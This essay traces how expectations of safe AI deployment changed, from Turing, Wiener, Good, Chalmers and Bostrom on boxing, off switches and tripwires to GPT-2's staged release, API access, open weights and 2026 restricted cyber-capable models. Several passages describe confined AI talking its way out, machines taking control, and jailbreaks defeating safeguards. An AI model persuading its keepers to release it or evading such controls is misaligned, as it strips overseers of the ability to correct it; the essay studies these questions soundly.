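# How assumptions about safe AI deployment have changed, and what the changes teach

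## What people once expected safe deployment to look like

Deploying an AI system means putting it to use, whether by the public, a few selected customers or the staff of the company that built it. People have argued about how to do this safely since the early years of electronic computing, but for most of that time no dangerous system existed, so they reasoned about hypothetical ones. They pictured a small group of trusted operators, no connection to the outside world, and a person approving what the machine did. AI companies relaxed most of these precautions between 2019 and 2025, then brought some of them back in 2026.

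A *model* is the program that training produces, the part of an AI system that turns an input into an output. The best-known kind today is the language model, which learns from a large amount of text to predict the next word in a sequence. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden et al., 2023) describes two stages of training. Developers first pre-train the model on a very large body of text, then fine-tune it for a particular task, which takes far less time. Training produces a long list of numbers called the model's *weights*. Anyone who has the weights can run the model and fine-tune it for purposes its developer never intended, so a developer who publishes them (a release with *open weights*) cannot take the release back.

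An *agent* is an AI system that pursues a goal by taking a series of actions, such as running code or using websites, instead of only answering questions. *Safeguards* are the training, filters and monitoring a developer uses to try to stop a released model from helping to cause harm. A *risk norm* is a shared expectation about which precautions a responsible developer takes. It can work without being written down, and it can weaken without anyone announcing the change.

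### The early texts

In *Can digital computers think?*, a talk the BBC broadcast on 15 May 1951, Turing asked where people would stand if machines came to think better than they do. He allowed that people might keep the machines subservient, "for instance by turning off the power at strategic moments", but thought humanity would still feel greatly humbled (quoted in Wilks, 2019, *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*). The off switch thus entered the literature as a passing concession. Turing was blunter in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a talk he gave on a radio discussion programme the same year, where he said that at some stage "we should have to expect the machines to take control" (quoted in Muehlhauser, 2012, *AI Risk & Opportunity*).

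Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in living things and machines), discussed the off switch in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960). He began with the popular belief that since people make machines, they can interfere with their operation at any time. Because of this belief, he wrote, many people had "pooh-poohed the dangers".

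Wiener objected that a machine could act too fast for people to know when to switch it off. After ten to twenty hours of play, draughts programs of the day could beat the people who had programmed them, and a person might work out what such a machine had been doing only long after it had finished. Wiener compared the problem to ataxia, a nervous disease in which the muscles work but send back no signal about where the limbs are, so the patient cannot stand. He also described a bottle factory owner who programs his factory for maximum output and is bankrupted by unsaleable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped six months earlier. Wiener concluded that anyone who starts a machine too fast to interfere with "had better be quite sure" that the purpose put into it is the one they really want.

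I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing during the war, was far more eager for the machines to arrive. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) guessed that they would come in 1978. He wanted there eventually to be only one of these "futuristic oracles", under United Nations control, because he feared that several would come into conflict. Three years later, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) opened with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early. The paper became famous for its argument that a machine better than people at every intellectual activity, including designing machines, could design a better one, and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Good wrote that the first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough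 to tell us how to keep it under control".

People who quote the passage nearly always cut that proviso, along with the opening line about survival, according to a piece on Gizmodo. Without the proviso, the passage reads as a promise, but Good's claim depends on a condition that he gave no method for meeting. The condition is also close to circular, because people are to learn how to control the machine from a machine that they already control well enough to get an honest answer.

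Good had become more uneasy by the time of *Some future social repercussions of computers* (Good, 1970), which proposed an association to deal with the dangers. In the extracts that Muehlhauser reproduces, Good argues against the idea that operators could just cut the power. He said the machine could recommend who its operators should be and that they be paid well, and later replace them with robots. He advised people to watch the machine's "motivation", as they should with politicians.

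The philosopher David Chalmers gave the most systematic early account of these precautions in *The Singularity* (2010). He divided them into internal constraints, on what an AI values, and external constraints, on its relations with people. In discussing external constraints, he wrote that even if designers have made their systems benign, they will want to verify this before allowing them "unfettered access to our world". He proposed building the first such systems inside simulated worlds and watching them there. He had called this the safest route in a talk the year before, according to the blog report *The leakproof singularity* (2009).

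In the paper, Chalmers conceded that no simulated world would hold a superintelligence. Observing the system lets information out, and the people guarding it could be persuaded to release it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had founded an institute for AI safety in 2000, once played a confined AI in a role-play and persuaded the human gatekeeper to release him. Chalmers still recommended confining AI in simulated worlds in the early stages, when the systems would be weaker and people could learn from observing them.

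Nick Bostrom, another philosopher, gathered these ideas into a book. Bostrom (2014), in *Superintelligence*, treated confinement as one of several ways to limit what an AI can do. *Superintelligence 13*, a chapter summary for an online reading group, lists them:

- boxing, which keeps contact between the AI and the outside world to a minimum;
- incentives, which make cooperation the AI's best option;
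- stunting, which holds down its abilities or its information;
- tripwires, which test it without its knowledge and shut it down if it crosses a line.

In remarks that appear in Hot Air's *How to create super-intelligent machines that won't kill us* (2015), Bostrom said that confining an AI to a box could help in the initial stages, but that nobody could keep the genie in the bottle "forever, or even for a short time".

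Few people had reason to act on this advice, and no company had a product to which it plainly applied. Works in Progress' *AI from Superintelligence to ChatGPT* (2022) describes the risks of AI as a niche concern in 2014, when most AI systems were still weak.

### The four precautions

Four precautions run through these texts, and each has a counterpart in what AI companies later did or declined to do.

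**Vetted users.** The modern form is restricted access, where only people or organisations that the developer has checked may use a model. Good's version was more drastic, with one machine and one owner. Chalmers thought that an AI without goals of its own, which only answered questions or did set tasks, might pose fewer risks, "at least if it is in the hands of a responsible controller". Bostrom made the same worry explicit in the summary of his next chapter, *Superintelligence 15*, where an "oracle" (an AI that does nothing but answer questions) can work exactly as intended and still do harm because someone misuses it. Good was thinking of governments, and none of the three writers explains how a company that sells access by subscription should decide which of its thousands of customers to turn away.

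**No internet connection.** Containment means keeping an AI system cut off from the internet and other outside systems. Chalmers expected that the makers of a simulated world could later choose to give the AI systems inside it internet access, among other things, and he noted that many of the benefits might come from that access. In 1966 a writer named Cade, whom Muehlhauser quotes, described a similar trade-off for a government with a superhuman machine. If the government restricts the data the machine receives, it gets worse political and economic advice. If it doesn't, it hands control of the country to the machine. Cade expected governments to give up the restriction. In 1993 Vernor Vinge thought confinement impractical for a different reason: a mind running a million times faster than its keepers would find some "helpful advice" that set it free. Others later said that a fully contained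 AI is safe but useless.

**Human approval of actions.** This idea descends from Turing's power switch but requires more, since a person has to agree before the machine acts. Bostrom's version was the "genie", an AI that carries out one command and waits for the next, with a preview function that describes what it is about to do. *Superintelligence 15* raises two difficulties. First, reading and approving previews takes labour and time, perhaps too much for supervised systems to compete with unsupervised ones. Second, a preview is a summary, and an AI that has unknowingly misunderstood what its user values can't tell which details the user needs to see. Wiener's point about speed also applies.

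Some writers expected rules, binding developers more than machines, to be fixed before the danger arrived. Good hoped in 1970 that people would have discussed the safeguards thoroughly by 1980. Bostrom had a stronger reason for urgency, which John Danaher set out in a commentary on the website of the IEET, a technology think tank. Control methods have to be in place before an AI becomes superintelligent, because afterwards it may have such an advantage that nobody can impose them. Chalmers suggested making the first advanced systems strongly averse to creating successors, so that people could pause to study them and decide whether to go on. He called this a cautious intelligence explosion and said that it was "very far from foolproof".

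### What "assumed" can mean

"People used to assume AI would stay in a box" is an ambiguous summary of this history. It could mean that people predicted developers would keep AI there, that they thought developers ought to, or that they dismissed worries about AI because developers obviously would.

When a company connects its model to the internet, the forecast that companies would keep models offline turns out to be wrong. The norm that they should do so can survive a violation, but it eventually stops being a norm if everyone ignores it. The argument that a worry could be dismissed because models would be offline loses its premise, so the worry has to be considered again.

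The early texts contain many norms but very few reassuring forecasts. Chalmers, the clearest case, recommended constraints but warned in the same pages that financial, intellectual or military competition might push developers to ignore them. He had asked cadets and staff at West Point, the US military academy, whether the government would try to prevent the creation of such AI systems. They agreed that it would not, since holding back would only make it more likely that a foreign power got there first. Cade made a similar forecast, and Bostrom expected developers to grow complacent as early systems behaved well. The loosening after 2019 would have disappointed these writers more than it surprised them.

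The debating point is harder to trace. In *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?*, a page on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares recall sceptics objecting fifteen years earlier that "nobody would be dumb enough to give an AI much freedom of action", and that anyone building advanced AI would surely let it deal only with trained and suitably paranoid gatekeepers. Yudkowsky and Soares name no sceptic, and they are recalling an argument they believe they have won. Wiener's complaint about the public of 1960 has the same weakness, since he too was paraphrasing people he disagreed with.

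Sceptics who wrote for themselves tended to make different arguments. The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci, in another article for the IEET, called Chalmers's talk of simulated evolution "bizarre", partly because he thought computers were nowhere near intelligent. *Superintelligence 13* quotes two writers who come closer. Brian Clegg, reviewing Bostrom's book, thought Bostrom had too readily assumed that containment was impossible and had neglected crude remedies, such as shutting down the power station that supplies the AI. Kevin Kelly wrote that "we'll reprogram the AIs if we are not satisfied with their performance" and that there would be "tons of scrutiny" of what AIs did. With the second remark, Kelly did offer a forecast of good behaviour as reassurance, but the forecast was that people would watch AI systems, not that they would confine them.

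The objection Yudkowsky and Soares remember is different from the ones in print. They may well have heard it often, in conversation or in online threads, where people argue more carelessly than in book reviews. It held that developers would withhold freedom from an AI, whereas Clegg and Kelly claimed that people could take the freedom back. A company that gives its model internet access refutes the first claim but not the second. The second depends on people noticing trouble in time and still being able to act on it, which Wiener had doubted in 1960.

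## Restricting access to trusted users, 2019 to 2025

On 14 February 2019, OpenAI, then a little-known research lab in San Francisco, announced a language model called GPT-2 and declined to publish it. AI researchers usually shared their trained models, so the refusal drew about as much attention as the model did. Good and Chalmers had imagined keeping superhuman machines in trusted hands, but OpenAI was restricting a much weaker system, which sometimes made basic errors such as describing fires burning under water.

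### GPT-2's staged release

GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters (the individual numbers in its weights) and had learned from the text of eight million web pages. Given an opening, it could continue for several coherent paragraphs, although even on familiar subjects only about half its attempts were reasonable. OpenAI's announcement, *Better language models and their implications* (2019), listed four ways people might abuse it: writing misleading news articles, impersonating others online, automating abusive or fake posts on social media, and automating spam and phishing. People already did all of these things, but machine-written text would make them cheaper. The list did not include harm the model might cause by itself.

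That day OpenAI published a technical paper and only a 124-million-parameter version of the model, about 8% of the full size. It withheld the full model's weights, the training code and the dataset. The company called the decision an experiment, said it was not sure the decision was right, and promised to discuss it again in six months.

In May, OpenAI released a version with 355 million parameters and called its procedure *staged release*, which meant publishing a family of models one at a time, smallest first, and looking for harm in the intervals. The February announcement had contained no such schedule, and MIT Technology Review described the change as a revised stance. OpenAI justified releasing the new version on the grounds that it was much less risky than the full model and that many other groups could already train something as good. Critics had earlier cited the ease of copying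 GPT-2 as a reason not to withhold it.

By August, when it released the 774-million-parameter version, OpenAI had agreements with four research partners. Cornell University tested how readily people believed the model's text. The Middlebury Institute's centre on terrorism and extremism studied how extremists could use the model, and the University of Oregon tested it for bias. The University of Texas at Austin studied whether software could still detect the model's output after the model had further training.

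In early Cornell research, 72% of one group of readers judged GPT-2's news articles credible, compared with 83% for real *New York Times* articles, although a person had first picked out the better GPT-2 samples. In a post announcing the release of a language model, OpenAI wrote that findings like this made it more cautious about releasing such models.

OpenAI released the full model in November. By then Cornell had repeated its survey without a person choosing the samples, and readers had scored the text's credibility out of ten. The 355-million-parameter model got 6.07, the 774-million-parameter model 6.72 and the full model 6.91. OpenAI treated the small final increase as a reason to release. This is an argument from marginal risk, the risk a release adds to what people can already get. That baseline included the 774-million-parameter model, which OpenAI itself had released three months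 earlier, so each stage of a staged release makes the next one easier to justify.

Other findings were less reassuring. Middlebury's researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 on four sets of extremist writing (white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist), and the resulting models produced propaganda consistent with each ideology. OpenAI's detector recognised the full model's text about 95% of the time, which the company thought was too low to rely on the detector alone. In August, OpenAI had estimated that a working system would need to be at least 99.9% accurate, because wrongly flagging one in twenty genuine posts would be unworkable on a website with millions of them.

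*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes how OpenAI searched for actual misuse of GPT-2, and the findings favoured release. The paper sorts possible abusers into low-skilled trolls, people with enough programming skill to build a spam tool, and well-funded groups such as state agencies. OpenAI then monitored websites and anonymous forums with a history of spreading disinformation and organising hate campaigns. It found people discussing how to misuse GPT-2, but no sign that anyone had written code to do so. These people showed little understanding of the technology, and their discussions had declined by the May release.

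This was decent evidence about trolls but poor evidence about state agencies, which don't make their plans on public forums. Solaiman and colleagues conceded this, adding that several governments had experimented with GPT-2 and similar models. Nine months of forum posts also couldn't show what people would do with the full model, because the public didn't have it, so OpenAI was extrapolating from the smaller ones. Other developers had also released larger models since August, and OpenAI said it was finishing the sequence to give the field a complete test case. The full release therefore followed both a lack of visible harm and the arrival of competitors, and by then withholding the model would have protected very little.

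### The objections

Most of the criticism arrived within a day of the announcement. Jeremy Howard, who had helped develop the techniques behind such models, was more sympathetic than most of his colleagues. In *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019), he reported that academics who worked on language mostly thought the model was nothing special and that OpenAI was withholding it to generate hype.

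Howard estimated that eighty graphics processors could train a copy in a month for about $50,000 at Amazon's rates, or perhaps twice that with trial and error. A group with eight processors could do it in ten months for around $20,000. Withholding the model would therefore give others at least a couple of months to prepare. Howard thought the delay worthwhile, like the warning that computer security researchers give before they publish a flaw.

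But it would also shut out small groups, while anyone with $100,000 to spend could still get the technology. Howard most feared abuse by a foreign government running a disinformation campaign, and a government could afford that. He thought the best defence was a broad community equipped with the same tools. He wrote that he didn't know whether OpenAI should release the model.

OpenAI wrote in February 2019 that some researchers could reproduce GPT-2, and that it hoped only to limit how many did so at first and to give everyone else time to talk. By August it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated the model but knew of no public release of a full-size copy, so the delay had lasted about six months. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, decided against publishing his copy after talking to other researchers. Students at Brown University published theirs, partly to show that the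 model could be copied.

OpenAI responded to the complaint about exclusion with the partnerships, the smaller models and a large collection of text samples from all four model sizes, which outsiders could use to build detectors. But the four partners were a tiny part of the field, and the agreements took a long time to negotiate. The restriction also had defenders outside the company. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* rejected the comparison with Photoshop, arguing that fakery had never been so easy and that people had never relied so heavily on social media for the truth.

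The accusation of publicity-seeking is harder to settle because it concerns motive. Howard pointed out that OpenAI's staff had written at length about malicious uses of AI, and that the lead author of the best-known paper on the subject had taken part in the GPT-2 decision. This makes a pure stunt unlikely. But OpenAI did get publicity, and Solaiman and colleagues attributed the forum talk about misusing GPT-2 to the press coverage of its announcement.

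### What Clark thought he had misjudged

Jack Clark, who helped write the 2019 announcement, reviewed the list of feared abuses in *Import AI 375* (Clark, 2024), after he had moved to Anthropic, a rival developer. He found that all of them had happened, but mostly years later, with much better systems, and with less effect than he had expected. In his view, the list had missed the most disruptive use of language models so far, which was filling the internet with low-grade text to make money.

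Clark traced the error partly to a habit of asking what an evil OpenAI would do with the technology. Few organisations have OpenAI's skill, and abuse spread once simple products such as ChatGPT had made the technology usable by everyone else. He also thought OpenAI had run too few experiments. It had studied whether people believed synthetic news, but it had warned about impersonation without testing it.

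Clark suspected that the restriction had also backfired by provoking people to build and publish their own models. He named OpenGPT-2, Salesforce's CTRL and GROVER. OpenGPT-2, which the Brown students built, fits his account well. GROVER is a poor example, because its makers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI released it in steps and discussed the dangers with OpenAI. Salesforce published CTRL with an analysis of how such models might affect society. On this evidence, OpenAI's restriction provoked some developers and set an example of caution for others.

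His point about cost is stronger. By Clark's rough estimate, a model that cost $100,000 to train in 2019 would have cost about $500 five years later, and he concluded that nobody can control a technology whose price falls so fast. This does show that withholding a particular model does little more than delay others from getting similar capabilities. The value of that delay depends on what people do with it and on how soon the danger arrives, and with GPT-2 the danger was years away. The newest models are also much harder to copy than GPT-2 was. OpenAI (2024) put the cost of creating a highly capable one at hundreds of millions of dollars or more.

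The experience left Clark wary of licensing AI developers and of other rules based on confident forecasts. He kept one recommendation from 2019, that governments should measure what AI systems can do and how they spread.

### GPT-3: keeping the weights, admitting the customers

A developer can restrict who uses a model, who holds its weights, or both. OpenAI eventually let anyone use GPT-2 and download its weights. From June 2020, it kept the weights of GPT-3, a much more capable successor, on its own computers, but let approved customers send text to the model and get text back through an *API*, an interface that lets one program use another.

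Irene Solaiman, who had led the GPT-2 report, later put the options in order. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, distinguished six levels of access:

- fully closed, where nobody outside the developer can use the system;
- gradual or staged, where the developer opens the system in steps over a set period;
- hosted, where people use it through the developer's own website or app;
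- API access, where customers can also build it into their own software;
- downloadable, where people can get the weights and run the model themselves;
- fully open, where they can get everything, including the training data.

The more open a system is, the easier it is for outsiders to study and the harder it is for its developer to control. Solaiman plotted the systems announced between 2018 and 2022 and found that releases tended to become more closed after GPT-2. Small language models mostly stayed open, while large companies kept the most powerful ones closed. The weights of the best models became harder to get, even as the models became easier to use.

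OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons for offering GPT-3 through an API. It would bring in revenue, spare customers the expense of running such a large model, and let the company cut off anyone who misused the model, which is impossible once the weights are released. People had to request access, and any product built on GPT-3 had to pass a review before launch. Reviewers asked who the end users were and how the developer planned to deal with misuse. They worried most about open-ended products, which let people generate large amounts of text on any topic.

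This approach applied the early texts' idea of a vetted user in a commercial setting. OpenAI had received tens of thousands of applications by September 2020, when it also licensed GPT-3 to Microsoft (OpenAI, 2020). By March 2021, more than 300 products were using the model, which was generating 4.5 billion words a day, according to OpenAI's *GPT‑3 powers the next generation of apps* (2021).

OpenAI (2021) removed the waiting list on 18 November 2021. It credited better safeguards, including models that followed instructions more closely and a free content filter. Developers could now start experimenting immediately, but still had to pass a review before releasing a product to the public. In *OpenAI's GPT-3 gets a little bit more open* (2021), Axios interpreted the move as a sign that OpenAI believed it could monitor GPT-3 well enough to make it more widely available.

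Some evidence lay behind that belief, though OpenAI published the fullest account afterwards. *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) reports that OpenAI had stopped hundreds of people trying to misuse GPT-3. The company had prepared mainly for political disinformation, but many of the people it caught wanted something else, such as spam for dubious medical products or role-play of racist fantasies. It had also capped the length of GPT-3's output because it expected propagandists to want long articles, but a pilot study found that such caps had little effect on how often people broke the rules.

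OpenAI could hardly have learned these things by keeping GPT-3 in the laboratory. They show that a developer can discover from real use that it has been guarding against the wrong abuses. They are weaker support for ending the waiting list, because the cases OpenAI caught are little guide to how many it missed. Commercial demand had also been building for more than a year, and the company had said from the start that it wanted the revenue.

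### DALL-E 2 and an open competitor

OpenAI followed the same pattern with DALL-E 2, a system that makes images from written descriptions. In spring 2022 it admitted 200 artists, researchers and other trusted users. It then let in up to 1,000 people a week, and after it began charging, it let in more than a million people.

Stable Diffusion, a similar system from the London start-up Stability AI, was also released in stages. Over 10,000 people tested a hosted version, making 1.7 million images a day, and researchers could apply for the weights, according to Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Launch Announcement*. By Solaiman's count, the weights leaked 12 days after the hosted release. Users of the anonymous message board 4chan had the weights before the official release and used them to make pornographic fakes of celebrities, according to AI Incident Database's *Incident 314*. Stability AI's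 chief executive called the leak "unfortunate", according to a TechCrunch report quoted in Mind Matters (2022).

The leak made the model public only days early, since Stability AI had already promised to release it soon. Willison (2022), in *Stable Diffusion is a really big deal*, dated that release to 22 August and thought the crucial difference from DALL-E was that people could get the whole model. The remaining precautions, described in Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Public Release*, were a licence that made users responsible for ethical and legal use and a filter for unwanted images, though users could switch the filter off.

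About five weeks later OpenAI dropped DALL-E 2's waiting list. OpenAI's *DALL·E now available without waitlist* (2022) credited stronger filters against sexual and violent images and new ways of detecting misuse, and mentioned no competitor. Competition probably hastened the decision, because a waiting list keeps an ability from people only while they can't get it elsewhere, and after 22 August anyone with a good graphics card could. The list might have ended soon anyway, since the filters may well have improved and DALL-E 2 already had more than 1.5 million users.

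### ChatGPT, LLaMA and the return of open weights

On 30 November 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT free and without a waiting list to anyone in a supported country who made an account. Developers were already using models from the same family through the API, and OpenAI had two years of experience policing the use of GPT-3. No leak had forced the company to release it. Of all the steps towards wider use, this is perhaps the one most likely to have been based on evidence about harm.

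However, this evidence came from developers whose products OpenAI had reviewed. ChatGPT let the public ask a model directly for text about anything, which was very close to the open-ended kind of product that OpenAI's reviewers had considered most prone to misuse in 2020. OpenAI no longer chose its users, though it could still monitor what they did and close their accounts.

In February 2023, Meta announced a family of language models called LLaMA and offered the weights to researchers who applied. Within about a week, someone had shared the weights as a torrent, which passes files between users and leaves no central copy to take down. A guest on The Jim Rutt Show recalled that an academic email address had been enough to get access (*Transcript of Currents 087*). Solaiman had warned that a developer that hands out weights can't fully monitor whether the recipients pass them on. A developer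 can close the account of a customer who misuses a hosted model, but a single recipient who shares the weights ends the restriction for everyone.

Meta released the next version, Llama 2, to almost anyone, including businesses, in July 2023. The leak that preceded this release may not have caused it, because Meta had offered an earlier language model, OPT-175B, for download before LLaMA existed, and companies have commercial reasons to give weights away. The reasons OpenAI listed were brand, recruitment and the chance to attract outside developers who improve the company's technology.

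OpenAI returned to open weights because of a competitor. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of a model that rivalled OpenAI's best. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, came close to saying that this prompted the change when he conceded that DeepSeek had reduced OpenAI's lead and that his company had been "on the wrong side of history" about opening its technology (Fortune, 2025). An executive at Databricks, a data company, told Fortune that value was moving from the models to the systems that customers build around them, and that open weights would let OpenAI reach customers who didn't want ChatGPT. In August 2025 OpenAI published gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2.

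### Test, add safeguards, release

As developers stopped choosing their users, they came to rely on testing models and adding safeguards before release. In 2022, OpenAI first tested a new model for harmful behaviour, then gave it to a small group and tried risky uses in pilot projects. It also limited how much each customer could generate and reviewed incidents afterwards. The *GPT-4 System Card* describes more elaborate testing in 2023, when OpenAI brought in outside specialists to examine the model's behaviour in high-risk fields. OpenAI called the wider policy *iterative deployment*, which means releasing successive models widely and learning about their risks from use.

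Under the new routine, the developer assesses whether a model and its safeguards are good enough for users it doesn't trust, whereas restricted access requires it to assess whether it can trust each user. The new routine is far more practical commercially because the developer makes one assessment per model instead of one per customer.

When a developer hosts its model, it can trust the wrong user without disaster, because it can still intervene. OpenAI reported that it had worked with Microsoft to find and cut off state-backed hackers who were using GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. If the weights had been public, the hackers could have run the models on their own machines, where neither company would have seen them.

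Developers who release a model's weights lose this second chance, and users can often remove the safeguards too, as they could with Stable Diffusion's filter. OpenAI argued that anyone testing an open model should therefore also test what a malicious user could turn it into by fine-tuning. Before releasing gpt-oss-120b in 2025, the company trained a version to be as dangerous as it could make it in biology and cybersecurity, and judged that even this version fell short of the level it called "High".

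The term "staged release" became vaguer over time, according to a forum post titled *Staged release*. In 2019 it meant publishing the weights of successively larger models. For hosted models it came to mean almost any limited initial release, such as one with fewer users or fewer features. *Staged release* argued that limiting the initial release probably adds little while each model is only slightly better than the last, provided that the developer tests well and keeps its safeguards strong. It added that no laboratory seemed to be doing all of that very well. It expected staging to matter more once a small advance could make catastrophic misuse possible. That concern became practical in 2026 with Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview.

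## The return of restricted access in 2026

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced a language model, Claude Mythos Preview, and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. Mythos Preview was exceptionally good at finding security flaws in software and at writing *exploits*, programs or inputs that use a flaw to crash a computer or take it over. By then developers routinely tested a model, added safeguards and released it, but Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected companies and nonprofits, so that they could repair their software before attackers had a similar model. It called the programme Project Glasswing.

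### Why Anthropic withheld the model

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that Mythos Preview found thousands of serious flaws in a few weeks, including some in every major operating system and web browser, and that it found nearly all of them without human guidance. This skill came from the model's general ability to write and reason about code, which is also what many customers pay for. Anthropic did not yet have safeguards that could reliably block the dangerous uses, and it planned to test new ones on a less capable model first. It also expected other developers, some perhaps less careful, to reach the same level soon.

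This was an argument for a head start, like Howard's about GPT-2, which compared OpenAI's delay to a security researcher's advance warning. With Mythos Preview the comparison became literal, because software makers needed time to fix actual flaws.

Anthropic also had much better evidence of danger than OpenAI had in 2019. OpenAI could show that readers found GPT-2's articles credible, but the harm depended on what propagandists would do with them. Anthropic could point to specific software flaws that other people could check. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years and let an attacker crash any machine running it just by connecting. Another was in FFmpeg, a common tool for handling video, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the flaw. The maintainers had already fixed both. For many of the flaws still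 awaiting repair, Anthropic published cryptographic hashes, short codes that don't reveal the details but let anyone confirm later that the company had them at the time.

The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* compares the two decisions and includes Anthropic's figures for exploits. In a test on flaws in the Firefox browser, Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits, while Anthropic's previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6, had produced two in several hundred attempts.

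Outside testers soon confirmed the jump. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, gave Mythos Preview a 32-step simulated attack on a company network, and the model completed every step in three of ten attempts (Mosk, *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, 2026). No earlier model had completed the whole attack. The simulated network was undefended, so the result is weaker evidence that the model could breach a well-defended company.

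None of this showed how many criminals would use the model or how much damage they would do. But predicting harm from the model's abilities took less guesswork than it had with GPT-2. People already break into computers for money, and finding new security flaws had required rare expertise, whereas almost anyone can write a misleading article without GPT-2.

The old suspicion that developers restrict models to get publicity also returned. Simon Willison, quoted in The Decoder, said that calling a model too dangerous to release is a great way to create excitement about it, though he expected that the caution was warranted this time. He also pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 already had a strong reputation for finding flaws. This affects the marginal risk of releasing Mythos Preview, because an attacker denied access to it could try another model. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April, sixteen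 days after Anthropic's announcement. In an academic test on 898 real flaws, cited by Mosk, GPT-5.5 produced working exploits for 120 and Mythos Preview for 157. The public version of GPT-5.5 had safeguards against such uses, so by late April the public's protection depended partly on whether those safeguards worked.

### How Project Glasswing worked

Anthropic named twelve launch partners, counting itself. The others were Apple, Google, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud division; the chipmakers NVIDIA and Broadcom; the network and security firms Cisco, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks; the bank JPMorganChase; and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, without naming them. Some partners had been using the model for several weeks before the announcement.

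Partners could use Mythos Preview to search their own and open-source software for flaws, and to simulate attacks on their own systems. They reached it through Anthropic's API or a cloud provider, so Anthropic kept the weights and could cut off a partner that misused the model. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use and gave $4 million to groups that look after open-source software.

Within weeks the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. The slow part of the work was now checking the flaws, reporting them and writing fixes. On 2 June, *Expanding Project Glasswing* (Anthropic, 2026) announced about 150 more members in over 15 countries, many of them in power, water, healthcare and communications. Anthropic had chosen organisations for which a successful attack could be catastrophic, and estimated that for most of them, a major attack could affect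 more than 100 million people. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access.

Organisations had spent the previous two months lobbying for access, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026). An applicant that OpenAI rejected for GPT-3 in 2020 lost a chance to build a product, but an organisation that Anthropic left out in 2026 might have to defend itself with weaker tools than its competitors had.

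### One model in two versions

On 5 February 2026, two months before Glasswing, OpenAI started to sort users by trustworthiness through a programme called Trusted Access for Cyber. OpenAI explained in *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) that a request to find vulnerabilities in code could come from a programmer about to fix them or from someone planning an attack. A filter that sees only the request has to allow both people or block both, so OpenAI decided to check who was asking.

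A week after Anthropic's announcement, OpenAI extended the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. Those in the highest tiers could apply for GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version with fewer restrictions. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) said the company did not think it "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves", which reads like a reply to Glasswing, although it names no one. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) also contrasted this approach with Anthropic's shorter list. But OpenAI was also releasing its most permissive model first to a limited group of vetted vendors, organisations and researchers, so the two companies differed mainly in how many people they let in.

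On 7 May, OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) described three levels of access to the company's next model, using a flaw that was already public as an example. If an ordinary user asks for a working exploit, GPT-5.5 refuses and offers safer help, such as a tool that checks whether a system is vulnerable. A vetted user gets the exploit, along with a deliberately vulnerable program to try it on. Only GPT-5.5-Cyber will run the exploit against a live server. OpenAI trained this version mainly to refuse less and did not intend it to be much more capable than the standard one.

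Anthropic adopted a similar arrangement on 9 June, when it released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to vetted partners, as Nolan reported in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* (2026). Both use the same underlying model. Fable 5 has *classifiers*, separate AI systems that detect requests about hacking, biology and chemistry, or copying the model's abilities. When a classifier detects such a request, Claude Opus 4.8, an older and weaker model, answers instead. Anthropic released Mythos 5 without the cybersecurity restrictions.

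Only a week earlier, Anthropic had written that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had safeguards robust enough for such a release. It had also said that the hard part was making them both strong and precise. Fable 5's safeguards were strong, but Anthropic admitted that they were too strict and would catch some harmless requests. Most questions about biology and chemistry went to the weaker model. Outside testers spent over 1,000 hours looking for a *universal jailbreak*, a trick that defeats a model's safeguards across a wide range of requests. They found none, though the UK institute made progress towards one in a brief test. Anthropic also began keeping records of all use of these models for 30 days to help it investigate attacks.

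The release lasted three days. On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to deny both models to every foreign national, including its own foreign employees, and the company shut them off for everyone to comply. The government gave no details of its concern. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) attributes the order to a narrow jailbreak, used in a demonstration to find a few minor, known flaws. Anthropic argued that other public models could find the same flaws, and it later restored both models. If its account is right, the government was objecting to any failure of the safeguards, while the company had promised only to make failures narrow or difficult to cause.

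OpenAI then applied the arrangement to a model it rated more dangerous. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reported on 1 September that Astra was the company's first model to reach "Critical", the level for models that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. The company had delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened its protections. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), it released GPT-6 Astra to the public on 3 September but at first limited the model's most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers.

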